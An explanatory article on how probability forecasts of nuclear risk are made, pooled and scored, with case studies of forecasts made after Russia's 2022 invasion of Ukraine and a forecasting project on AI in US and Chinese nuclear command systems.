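# Forecasting Geopolitical and Nuclear Risk with Structured Question Sets and Expert Panels

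## How probability forecasts are made, combined and scored

Nuclear risk forecasting means putting numerical probabilities on events such as the use of a nuclear weapon in war, a clash between nuclear-armed states, or the spread of artificial intelligence into the systems that direct nuclear forces. Research institutes, policy organisations and forecasting platforms have run several such exercises since 2022. The participants are domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of nuclear policy or of a region, and forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on other questions. They answer precisely worded questions with percentages. The organisers combine the answers to each question into one figure, and can score the answers against events once the date in the question has passed. Many disputes about the results concern the arithmetic used to combine and score the answers.

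### Why the question goes to people

The usual way to measure a risk is to count how often the event happens. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly chance that a person in the United States dies in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, based on the record from 1970 to 2007. Nuclear war has almost no such record, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States used two in August 1945. If the chance of use were the same every year, the probability of eighty years without use would be about 92% at a yearly chance of 0.1%, 45% at 1% and 9% at 3%. The historical record is therefore evidence against the 3% rate but barely distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, a tenfold difference.

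Climate science and epidemiology have computational models that work, but Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that such models cannot as readily capture the political and human factors behind nuclear risk. The alternative is judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh the evidence and state a probability. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that anyone can assign a probability to a one-off event. In practice, forecasters treat the probability as a degree of belief and check how accurate a person's degrees of belief are over many questions.

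Words convey probabilities less clearly than numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as favourable odds. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

### Where superforecasters come from

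Most of the evidence that some people are good at forecasting comes from one programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran it from 2011 to 2015 as a series of tournaments between five university teams. IARPA's outline of the programme, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, gives the goal as better ways to "elicit, weight, and combine" the judgments of many analysts. The Good Judgment Project won every year, collecting over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events.

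*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork in its first year. For the second year, it put the top 2%, sixty people called superforecasters, into five elite teams of twelve. The researchers measured everyone by the Brier score, a squared error that in their version runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.5. For forecasts made in the first week of a question, superforecasters averaged 0.25, trained forecasters in ordinary teams 0.40, and untrained people working alone 0.46. By the last week the figures were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26.

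If the first-year leaders had merely been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average, but they did not. A follow-up paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found the same persistence two years in a row. Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from effort. They made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members, and frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in the project. Forecasters cannot update their answers to a one-off survey about 2045, so the first-week scores are probably a fairer guide to what superforecasters contribute to it.

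The time horizon is a larger gap. Questions in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that the project's forecasts, most of which looked one to six months ahead, provide little evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. An earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, asked experts about longer periods. Their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, although by less than Muehlhauser had expected, and only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005. Nobody has shown whether superforecasters keep their edge over two decades.

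### What experts and forecasters each bring

The common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% is weaker than it sounds. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces it to a comparison between an intelligence-community prediction market and the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts. The formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as the superforecasters, and part of its lead came from how it combined them. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. The review found surprisingly few studies that compare forecasters with experts, and in the best of them, on public health, the two groups performed about equally.

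Knowledge does seem to help, since Mellers and colleagues found that the project's better forecasters knew more about politics. However, *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) cites a ranking of the measures that correlate with individual accuracy, in which past accuracy comes first and tests of expertise come last. In reply to the 2022 review, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, recommended combining superforecasters and experts rather than choosing between them.

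On a mixed panel, the experts' role is meant to be explaining mechanisms, such as how a warning system fails, what a given government would treat as an attack, and which events would change the assessment. The forecasters contribute habits of estimation. They tend to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and adjust from there. They also have practice in distinguishing a 2% chance from a 10% chance. Organisers can combine the two groups' contributions in several ways.

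In one arrangement, experts brief the forecasters, who then give the probabilities. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) had nuclear and policy specialists brief a team of Pro Forecasters, whom the online forecasting platform Metaculus hires for their track record there. In 2022 Metaculus described them as its top 2%. The drawback of this arrangement is that the specialists' own probabilities never appear. Williams and colleagues had 110 experts and 41 superforecasters answer the same questions separately, which shows any disagreement between the two groups but does not resolve it.

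Organisers can also bring both groups together to discuss a question before anyone submits a forecast. The tournament evidence partly supports this, since teams there outperformed people working alone four years in a row. However, those teams were volunteers working through a website, with no senior official present. Mellers and colleagues list the known hazards of groups, including groupthink and a failure to bring out information that only one member holds. Independent answers also have a statistical advantage, because unrelated errors tend to cancel when the answers are averaged.

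### Writing a question that someone can answer

A forecast can be checked only if its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened, specify the event, threshold, date and source of evidence in advance. Muehlhauser collected old forecasts that show the difference. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by the year 2000, which anyone can check. One from 1964 expected a "central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The source matters too, because sources can disagree. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers later found two sources that differed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

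In their main survey question, Williams and colleagues asked whether, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. A single warhead detonated on a military base would almost certainly fall below this threshold, even though it would be the gravest nuclear event since 1945.

Even with careful wording, it can be unclear whether an event meets a question's definition. Wehsener and colleagues asked about Chinese military action in contested territory, which they defined as troops entering another country or crossing a line of actual control, with fighting that kills at least five people. In June 2020, twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley. The forecasters wanted to include the clash in their base rate but debated it at length, because public information did not establish exactly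 where the fighting took place or whether Chinese troops had crossed the line. A question about an ambiguous detonation at sea can run into the same problem.

Sometimes an unusual event satisfies a clearly worded question. One question in the 2011 tournament was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, the score a steady forecast of about 15% receives when the event occurs.

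### Conditional forecasts

Much of what policymakers want to know takes the form of an "if". A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another does, or does not, happen. Write C for a nuclear catastrophe and E for some earlier event, such as a war over Taiwan, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(C) = P(C|E)P(E) + P(C|not E)P(not E)

Suppose a forecaster gives event E a 10% chance, and gives catastrophe C a 20% chance if E happens and a 2% chance if it does not. The overall probability of catastrophe, P(C), is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.038, or 3.8%. The relative risk, P(C|E) divided by P(C), is 20 / 3.8, or about 5.3.

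The identity can be used to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. If the same forecaster had put the overall risk at 1%, the answers would conflict, because the case where E happens already contributes 2%. The identity also means that relative risk can never exceed 1/P(E), so an event with a 25% chance can at most quadruple a forecaster's overall estimate. Williams and colleagues asked for all three inputs on each of their cruxes, the questions whose answers would shift someone's view of the larger risk. The value of information is based on how much each answer would shift that view, weighted by how likely the answer is. The identity holds for each person but need not hold for a group's medians, since the median answer to each part may come from a different person.

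A forecast that assumes E can be scored only if E happens. It also reflects what E would reveal about the world, as well as what E would cause. Williams and colleagues use the example of a new arms control treaty between the United States and Russia. Learning of it might lower someone's estimate of the risk because there would be fewer weapons, or because the signing showed that relations had improved. Only the reduction in weapons is an effect of the treaty. In their survey on policies, they told participants to count only the causal effect, which is the right instruction but hard to follow.

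### Combining forecasts

If five people give the same event probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the arithmetic mean is 5.3% and the median, or middle answer, is 1%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1.4%. This method converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The combined forecast therefore ranges from one in a hundred to about one in nineteen, depending on the method.

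The rules differ in how much each forecast affects the result. The single 20% forecast contributes three quarters of the mean. The table shows the effect of changing one of the extreme forecasts while keeping the other four the same.

| Rule | Original set | Highest answer goes from 20% to 40% | Lowest answer goes from 0.1% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
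| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

A high forecast can raise the mean substantially, but a very low one barely reduces it. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low forecasts, perhaps too sensitive. Someone who carelessly types two extra zeros after the decimal point cuts the group's estimate by more than half, and a single answer of 0% reduces it to zero. Extreme forecasts in either direction have little effect on the median, which is an advantage unless the outlier happens to know something.

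The right pooling rule depends on why one thinks the forecasters disagree. If exactly one of the five has the correct model and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean is correct, and the real chance that the pessimist is right should keep the combined probability high. If all five forecasts are noisy readings of the same evidence, the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where the geometric rule becomes a simple average, and shows that for two forecasters the rule is exact when both reports repeat the same evidence.

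The median is a common choice for combining forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that it generally beat the mean on a sample of tournament questions. Wehsener and colleagues report the median of the Pro Forecasters, reasoning that each forecaster is already well calibrated. The public Community Prediction on Metaculus is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

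The Good Judgment Project's most successful rule for combining forecasts averaged their log odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then multiplied the result by a factor estimated from the data. A factor above 1 pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, a step known as extremizing. The reasoning is that if several people lean the same way for different reasons, the group knows more than its average member. On ordinary geopolitical questions, the rule beat a simple mean by as much as 60%.

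Extremizing is risky for rare catastrophes. A factor of 1.5 lowers the 1.4% in the example to about 0.18%. Nuclear specialists read much of the same open literature, so there is less reason to assume that their forecasts rest on separate evidence, and there is no set of past nuclear wars from which to estimate the factor.

### Scoring

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A good rule is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A simple rule that gives each forecaster the probability they put on what happened is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the roll of a die. The true chance of a six is about 17%, but under this rule someone who says 5% averages 0.80, while someone who says 17% averages only 0.72.

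The Brier score is proper. In its simple form it is

Brier = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and this is smallest exactly when p = q. The tournament version adds the same squared gap for the opposite outcome, so every yes-or-no score doubles: a 90% forecast of something that happens gets 0.01 in the simple form and 0.02 in the tournament form. The two are easy to mix up. Mellers and colleagues, in their 2019 chapter, write out the two-part sum for a 60% forecast that proved right and give the answer as 0.16, which belongs to the simple form; the sum is 0.32.

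The log score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect forecast gets a log score of zero, and any other forecast gets a negative score. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus prefers log scores partly because it aims to forecast consequential events with probabilities near 0% or 100%, and the Brier score barely changes between one small probability and another.

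On top of this the platform builds its peer score, which asks how a forecaster did relative to everyone else on the same question:

Peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

The peer scores on any question add up to zero. Here are all three measures for three people who gave an event probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20%.

| Forecast | Brier: no event / event | Log: no event / event | Peer: no event / event |
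|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 / 0.98 | −0.01 / −4.61 | +12.7 / −230.3 |
| 5% | 0.0025 / 0.90 | −0.05 / −3.00 | +6.5 / +11.2 |
| 20% | 0.04 / 0.64 | −0.22 / −1.61 | −19.2 / +219.1 |

If an event does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 5% get almost the same Brier and log scores, which is why rare events are so hard to score. The log score separates the two forecasts far more sharply than the Brier score if the event does happen. Metaculus also limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a forecaster who thinks the chance of nuclear use in some short window is one in ten thousand cannot enter that probability.

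Timing also complicates scoring, because a question such as "will a nuclear weapon be used before 2030?" can resolve yes at any moment but can resolve no only at the end. If scores covered only the days up to resolution, forecasters could gain by starting too high and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the question's whole planned life and enters zeros for the days after an early resolution. The tournament's rule reportedly had no such protection and may have encouraged its forecasters to go somewhat too high on such questions.

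Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A well-calibrated person's 10% events happen about one time in ten. To measure it, Mellers and colleagues sorted forecasts into narrow bins and took the average squared gap between the forecasts in each bin and how often the events came about. It is one part of the Brier score, which splits up as

Brier = calibration error − discrimination + variability

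Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that do not. Variability is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of the events, and forecasters cannot affect it. If events happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 1% has no calibration error and scores 0.0099. A forecaster who always says 5% is wrong by a factor of five and scores 0.0115.

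The tournament forecasters were well calibrated overall but somewhat overconfident, especially when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Superforecasters were better calibrated than the ordinary trained teams. However, the calibration bins were about five percentage points wide, so they grouped forecasts of 2% with forecasts of 0.1%, and forecasts of nuclear use often lie in that range. For outcomes as distant as 2045, Williams and colleagues used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the experts' median answer.

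## Forecasts of nuclear use after Russia invaded Ukraine, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later President Vladimir Putin raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. Within two weeks, two groups of experienced forecasters were estimating the chance that the war would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. One group answered eight questions for Metaculus about the rest of the year. The other considered whether people should leave London, and a nuclear scholar soon publicly challenged its answer step by step.

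### The Metaculus panel

Metaculus recruited 13 Pro Forecasters for a private project. According to its report *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, Metaculus chose people who met most or all of five criteria: scores in the platform's top 2%, forecasts on at least 75 resolved questions, at least a year of experience, forecasts on a range of subjects, and a history of explaining their forecasts. None of the criteria concerned knowledge of nuclear weapons. The forecasters began on 5 March, wrote down their reasons and met twice by video call.

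None of the eight events happened in 2022. The table gives the panel's medians on 24 March and the simple Brier score for each one.

| Event before 2023 | Median | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear exchange between the US and Russia | 0.35% | 0.00001 |
| Russia detonates a nuclear weapon anywhere, tests included | 11% | 0.0121 |
| The US detonates one offensively | ≤1% | ≤0.0001 |
| A Russian weapon kills someone outside Russia | 2% | 0.0004 |
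| A Russian weapon detonates in a NATO country other than the US | ≤1% | ≤0.0001 |
| A Russian weapon detonates in the US | ≤1% | ≤0.0001 |
| A nuclear weapon detonates in Ukraine | ≤1% | ≤0.0001 |
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 35% | 0.1225 |

Metaculus defined a full-scale exchange as each side launching at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies, and admitted that this threshold was arbitrary. On the other seven questions, the platform accepted only forecasts between 1% and 99%, but many forecasters thought the true figure was below 1%. They put a full-scale exchange at about half the chance of a warhead detonating in the United States. That implies about a 0.7% chance of a detonation there, which was too low to enter. A research survey in April, *Before 5 August 2022, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022), avoided the problem by repeating an existing question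 and allowing three decimal places.

The panel thought a full-scale war was more likely to start with a false alarm or an accident than with deliberate escalation. One forecaster divided deliberate escalation into four steps: a clash with more than 100 NATO casualties, a NATO member invoking the alliance's mutual defence clause, a Russian detonation on NATO territory, and then full-scale war. The group put the probability of the full sequence considerably below 0.25%. Their base rate for false alarms was 4% a year, based on two incidents in fifty years, a Soviet satellite warning in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Neither alarm led to a launch. For false alarms to account for the whole 0.35%, roughly one in ten would have to end in a full-scale exchange.

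The 11% for any Russian detonation mostly reflected the possibility of a demonstration. A well-publicised test might frighten Western governments with less risk of retaliation than an attack. The forecasters considered a test irrational, but they were unsure of Putin's state of mind, and Russia had already misjudged the consequences of the invasion. They thought lethal use much less likely because NATO was avoiding direct involvement. It had rejected a no-fly zone and left its nuclear alert level unchanged. They noted that a February referendum had removed Belarus's constitutional commitment to stay free of nuclear weapons, but that Russia had few weapons it could deploy there quickly.

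The panel's average Brier score was about 0.017, and nine tenths of it came from the Belarus question. A forecast of 1% on every question would have scored better. The other seven questions amount to far fewer than seven separate tests, because a year without a nuclear detonation settles them all. Such a year is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the panel's numbers, since a 10% forecast of lethal Russian use would have fitted it almost as well as the panel's 2%.

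The Belarus forecast looks better in hindsight than its score, because the panel had identified a real possibility and the transfer came after the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Transfer Said Complete* (2024) reports that Russia and Belarus agreed in June 2022 to transfer tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, and that Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, later said the last warheads had arrived in October 2023.

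### The risk of dying in London

The London estimate came from Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) describes the group's score there as about twice as good as the next team's. Between 6 and 10 March, five members and three other forecasters estimated the risk of dying within a month from a nuclear explosion in London. They broke the question into four steps, each conditional on the ones before.

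| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within the month | 0.067% | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon then hits central London | 18% | 0.012% |
| A well-informed resident has not managed to leave | 25% | 0.0030% |
| The resident dies | 78% | 0.0024% |

The result is about 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with fifty years left to live, the expected loss is about ten hours. Samotsvety judged that the disruption and lost work from moving away would outweigh that loss, and did not recommend leaving.

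The estimate of 24 micromorts excludes the highest and lowest forecasts. The remaining forecasts ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts, less than a factor of ten. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), all eight ranged from 0.02% down to 0.000000005%, about seven orders of magnitude. Samotsvety's footnote gives a slightly narrower range, from 112.5 micromorts (0.011%) down to 0.0001 (0.00000001%), about six orders of magnitude. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps makes disagreements larger. If one forecaster's probability is ten times another's at each of three steps, their final estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

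Nearly all of this spread lies below the pooled estimate. The highest forecast was five to eight times the pooled figure, while the lowest was hundreds of thousands of times smaller. Because Samotsvety combined forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, including the two extremes would have lowered the result from 24 micromorts to 3.1. The low end hardly matters to a Londoner deciding whether to leave, who would stay at either 3.1 micromorts or 0.0001. The decision depends on whether the true risk could be ten or a hundred times higher than 24 micromorts.

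In the discussion under *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), one reader objected that 0.034%, the estimated chance of a nuclear exchange with extreme forecasts included, was about what one would expect in an average month, which March 2022 plainly was not. The reader thought it should be compared with the Cuban missile crisis and a few similar episodes. One of the forecasters replied that if events like those in Ukraine had a 10% chance of happening, the risk during them could be at most ten times the long-run average. A hundredfold increase would require those events to have had a chance of 1% or less, and the forecaster thought the chance of a serious worsening in Ukraine had been higher than 10%. The argument is sound, but it limits only how many times higher than the long-run average the risk could be, and people also disagreed about that average.

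They also disagreed about how to interpret past near misses. Given the list of close calls, the reader who wanted crisis comparisons found it hard to believe that the total risk over seventy years was below 50%, and thought the Cuban crisis alone contributed at least 20%. Another commenter argued that because so many close calls had ended without war, each one was probably less dangerous than it looked.

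### Scoblic's reply

Later in March, the nuclear scholar J. Peter Scoblic published a critique. Scoblic was at the think tank New America and had worked in the US Senate on approval of the New START arms control treaty. Josh Rosenberg, who worked with Philip Tetlock's research team, edited the critique. Scoblic had doubts about forecasting nuclear war at all, but gave his own estimates so that readers could see where he disagreed.

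His main change was to add a step at the beginning. Conventional fighting would almost certainly (95%) come before any nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, he argued, and it is easier to forecast because the two sides have a long history of confronting each other without going to war. He gave a 5% chance to a conventional war with at least 100 troops killed within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. The 25% blended his own judgment with an informal canvass of nuclear experts, whose answers varied widely. Together they give 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month if the risk is spread evenly. The rest of the calculation follows Samotsvety's steps:

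0.104% × 65% × 70% × 78% ≈ 0.037%

That is about 370 micromorts, about 15 times Samotsvety's figure. Scoblic's estimates were about 1.6 times higher for the chance of a nuclear exchange, 3.6 times higher for London being hit and 2.8 times higher for failing to get out. He gave the same estimate of 78% for the share of people who would die, after Samotsvety explained that it meant to include attacks with large strategic weapons. He thought a single tactical weapon would kill about 8% of people in central London.

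The extra step also shows a disagreement with the Metaculus panel, which thought a false alarm or accident was the most likely cause of full-scale war. A war that started this way would fall within the 5% of cases that Scoblic left out of his calculation, unless fighting had already begun. If conventional war came first, Londoners would have warning and could wait for it, but a false alarm might give them only minutes.

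The forecasts differed most on whether a nuclear weapon would hit London, which reflects an old argument in nuclear strategy about whether leaders can control escalation after the first nuclear strike. Samotsvety put the chance at 18% if NATO and Russia had already exchanged nuclear strikes. The group reasoned that leaders would have a chance to de-escalate at each step, and that hitting the capital of a nuclear-armed state would invite heavy retaliation. Scoblic answered that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", and that both sides would feel pressure to fire first rather than lose their weapons on the ground. He cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

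Scoblic also questioned part of the group's evidence. Samotsvety had started with a figure lower than researcher Luisa Rodríguez's earlier estimate of a 0.38% annual chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange. It did so partly because of "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but it linked that phrase to a page about the Moscow–Washington hotline, which was set up during the Cold War, in 1963. Several arms control treaties had since collapsed, and Scoblic would have raised Rodríguez's figure to 0.65%.

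Two of the forecasters, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, replied that two differences explained most of the gap. First, they said their readers were unusually likely to leave London early, some of them following a published list of triggers for departure, so 25% was reasonable for that audience. Using 25% lowers Scoblic's result to about 130 micromorts, close to the highest forecast in the group. Second, Rodríguez's 0.38% was an arithmetic mean of several estimates, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%. They thought this could account for another factor of 1.5 to 3.

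Scoblic agreed that people who followed the triggers would have a much better chance, although he doubted that many would stay away for months. He also said the lower average would slightly reduce his estimate of nuclear war. This second correction probably explains less of the gap than the forecasters thought, because Scoblic got his 1.25% by multiplying 5% by 25%, without using Rodríguez's figure. Even with both corrections applied in full, his estimate is still about two to four times higher than theirs. Most of the remaining gap comes from their disagreement about controlling escalation.

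He also objected to the units. He wrote that measuring nuclear war in lost hours equates it with "taking a brief nap every day", and that policymakers who see a 0.067% risk may decide it needs no attention.

### Whether nuclear war has a probability

Scoblic had remarked that 50/50 odds would not be unreasonable, given how little evidence there is on whether leaders can control escalation. Yagudin and Sempere disagreed that ignorance implies 50/50 odds. They listed four outcomes: a one-off accident, a conflict contained in Ukraine, one contained in Europe, and escalation to places such as London. They argued that someone with no idea which would happen should give each 25%. The forecasters then went below 25% for the last outcome because both sides would want to avoid it.

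Scoblic answered that the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. If all outcomes are treated as equally likely, the chance of London being hit is 50% with two outcomes, hit or not hit, and 25% with four. Splitting containment into a single battlefield, a single region, all of Ukraine, and Ukraine with its neighbours, while keeping the one-off accident, makes escalation to London one of six outcomes and gives it about 17%, which happens to be very close to the group's 18%. Scoblic is right that no neutral list exists, but this undermines his 50/50 as much as their 25%. Any defence of a number here has to rest on evidence about how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis.

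His deeper objection was that nuclear war comes close to Knightian uncertainty. Frank Knight distinguished risk, where past statistics support a probability, from uncertainty, where no such statistics exist. Scoblic quoted James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar who believes in probabilistic forecasting and has studied escalation for more than 15 years. Acton said of the probability of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude."

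The forecasters replied that one can always start with Laplace's law of succession. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Sempere applied it to the 69 years from 1953 to 2022, which gives 1/71, or 1.4% a year and 0.12% a month. He then halved the monthly figure, arguing that the rule tends to overestimate, and got 0.059%, close to the group's 0.067%. Scoblic asked whether anyone had tested such methods on rare events.

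Laplace's rule treats every year as an equivalent trial, so 1962 counts the same as 1995. The halving is a judgment, and the rule uses no information about Ukraine. The record since 1945 is barely enough to distinguish one low rate from another, which may be why the forecasts range down to such low values.

Deep uncertainty therefore seems a strong reason to distrust precise figures, and to doubt that a good record on ordinary questions guarantees accuracy on this one. It is a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether. Governments and residents had to act on some view of the danger, and Scoblic and the forecasters found by writing down probabilities that they disagreed mostly about evacuation and escalation. Scoblic himself thought that splitting the problem into steps made it more like ordinary risk, and that combining specialists with good forecasters might help.

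### The autumn of 2022

By October, Ukrainian forces were retaking territory and Putin had announced a partial mobilisation. Samotsvety (2022) asked seven forecasters how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Their combined forecast was 5.3% for the next month and 16% for the next year, with individual forecasts for the next month ranging from 0.1% to 27%. One forecaster cited a rule of thumb from the public platform Good Judgment Open that forecasts should never go below 5% when a decision depends on one person, because outsiders cannot see that person's constraints.

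The group again estimated the risk to London in steps, giving 5.3% for nuclear use in Ukraine, 2.5% for nuclear conflict then spreading beyond it, and 14% for a strike on London after that. Multiplying these gives about 0.02%. When asked directly for the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in October, the same forecasters gave 0.066%, more than three times as much. Part of the gap could come from wars that start outside Ukraine, which only the direct question covers, but its size suggests that the way of asking also affected the result. One forecaster worried about chaining conditional probabilities, since nobody knows how governments would behave once a nuclear weapon had been used.

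Conditional probabilities are also easy to misquote. The October update attributed to Scoblic a 5% chance of a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month, but his 5% was for a conventional war within a year. The mistake raised his estimate of the monthly risk of a strike on London from about 0.07% to 3.2%.

Other groups produced similar figures for nuclear use. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), 129 forecasters gave a probability of 7.7% for the month from 6 October. *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* reported a 4% chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe before the end of April 2023, less than half the same forecasters' figure from three weeks earlier. The forecast on the public version of the panel's Ukraine question, Metaculus' *Will at least one nuclear weapon be detonated in Ukraine before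 2023?*, was 7% in early October and ended at 1%. All of these questions resolved no.

### The Kherson estimate

According to the journalist Bob Woodward's book *War*, US intelligence made a much higher estimate in late September 2022, putting the chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the southern city of Kherson. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* reports that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, read the assessment "with dread". A diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow followed. Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, describes how US officials disagreed about what a later intelligence analysis of Russian discussions of nuclear use meant.

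The 50% applies only if an encirclement occurred, so an official who believed the intelligence could still have agreed with a forecaster who said 5%. Suppose encirclement had a 10% chance, and nuclear use had a 50% chance with an encirclement and a 1% chance without one. The 10% and the 1% are invented for illustration. The overall chance of use is then 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 5.9%, close to what Samotsvety and the RAND crowd gave for a month.

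Russian forces withdrew across the Dnieper in November 2022, and Ukraine never encircled them, so the estimate cannot be scored. The absence of a nuclear strike that autumn would be expected whether the true chance after an encirclement was 5%, 50% or 95%. People are therefore mistaken to cite it as proof that the intelligence was alarmist, or to cite the withdrawal as proof that the world narrowly avoided a 50% chance of nuclear use. The estimates for three of Samotsvety's four steps, and Scoblic's 25% and 65%, cannot be scored either, because no war between NATO and Russia has occurred.

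Even an encirclement would have provided only a limited test of the forecast. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so it would have taken many such forecasts to judge the source. Published accounts also give no deadline for the estimate and no definition of encirclement, and some omit the condition. *ALL THE PRESIDENTS MEN*, an extract from Woodward's book, describes the assessment rising from about 5% to 10% and then to 50%, without repeating that it applied only if troops were trapped.

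The warning was conditional on an encirclement, and it may have helped to prevent one. Woodward claims that Washington made Ukraine let the Russian troops retreat from Kherson without a major attack, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025). Governments have strong reasons to avoid the conditions that intelligence agencies describe as most dangerous, so the most alarming conditional forecasts are among the least likely to be scored.

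## Forecasts of AI in nuclear command and of US–China tension, 2022

Secrecy can make a forecast as hard to score as the Kherson estimate, because nobody scoring it can tell a hidden event from one that never happened. This was a central problem for a set of forecasts that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and Metaculus published in September 2022. The two organisations asked whether the United States and China would build artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, carry orders and direct nuclear forces. They also asked how likely the two countries were to clash.

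### From worst cases to questions

IST began by imagining worst-case scenarios. It worked out which trends would have to converge to produce them, then wrote questions about those trends with Metaculus. Nuclear and policy specialists informed the Pro Forecasters, who supplied the probabilities. According to Wehsener and colleagues, the larger aim was to estimate whether confidence-building measures would succeed. These are steps, such as hotlines and public declarations, that states take to reduce uncertainty about each other's intentions.

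The project produced nine forecasts, nearly all with a deadline of January 2028.

| Event | What counts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| US integrates a neural network into NC3 | Essential component in a listed function; public evidence by 2038 | 20% |
| China does the same | As above | 15% |
| US fields an armed unmanned naval vehicle | Offensive weapons, outside tests and exercises | September 2025 |
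| China does the same | As above | May 2026 |
| China's share of high-impact AI papers in 2027 | Papers with over 1.5 times the average citations for their field | 30% |
| Chinese kinetic action in contested territory | Troops cross into it and fight; at least five deaths | 27% |
| US–China air or sea incident | Military casualties; an aircraft or naval vessel involved | 19% |
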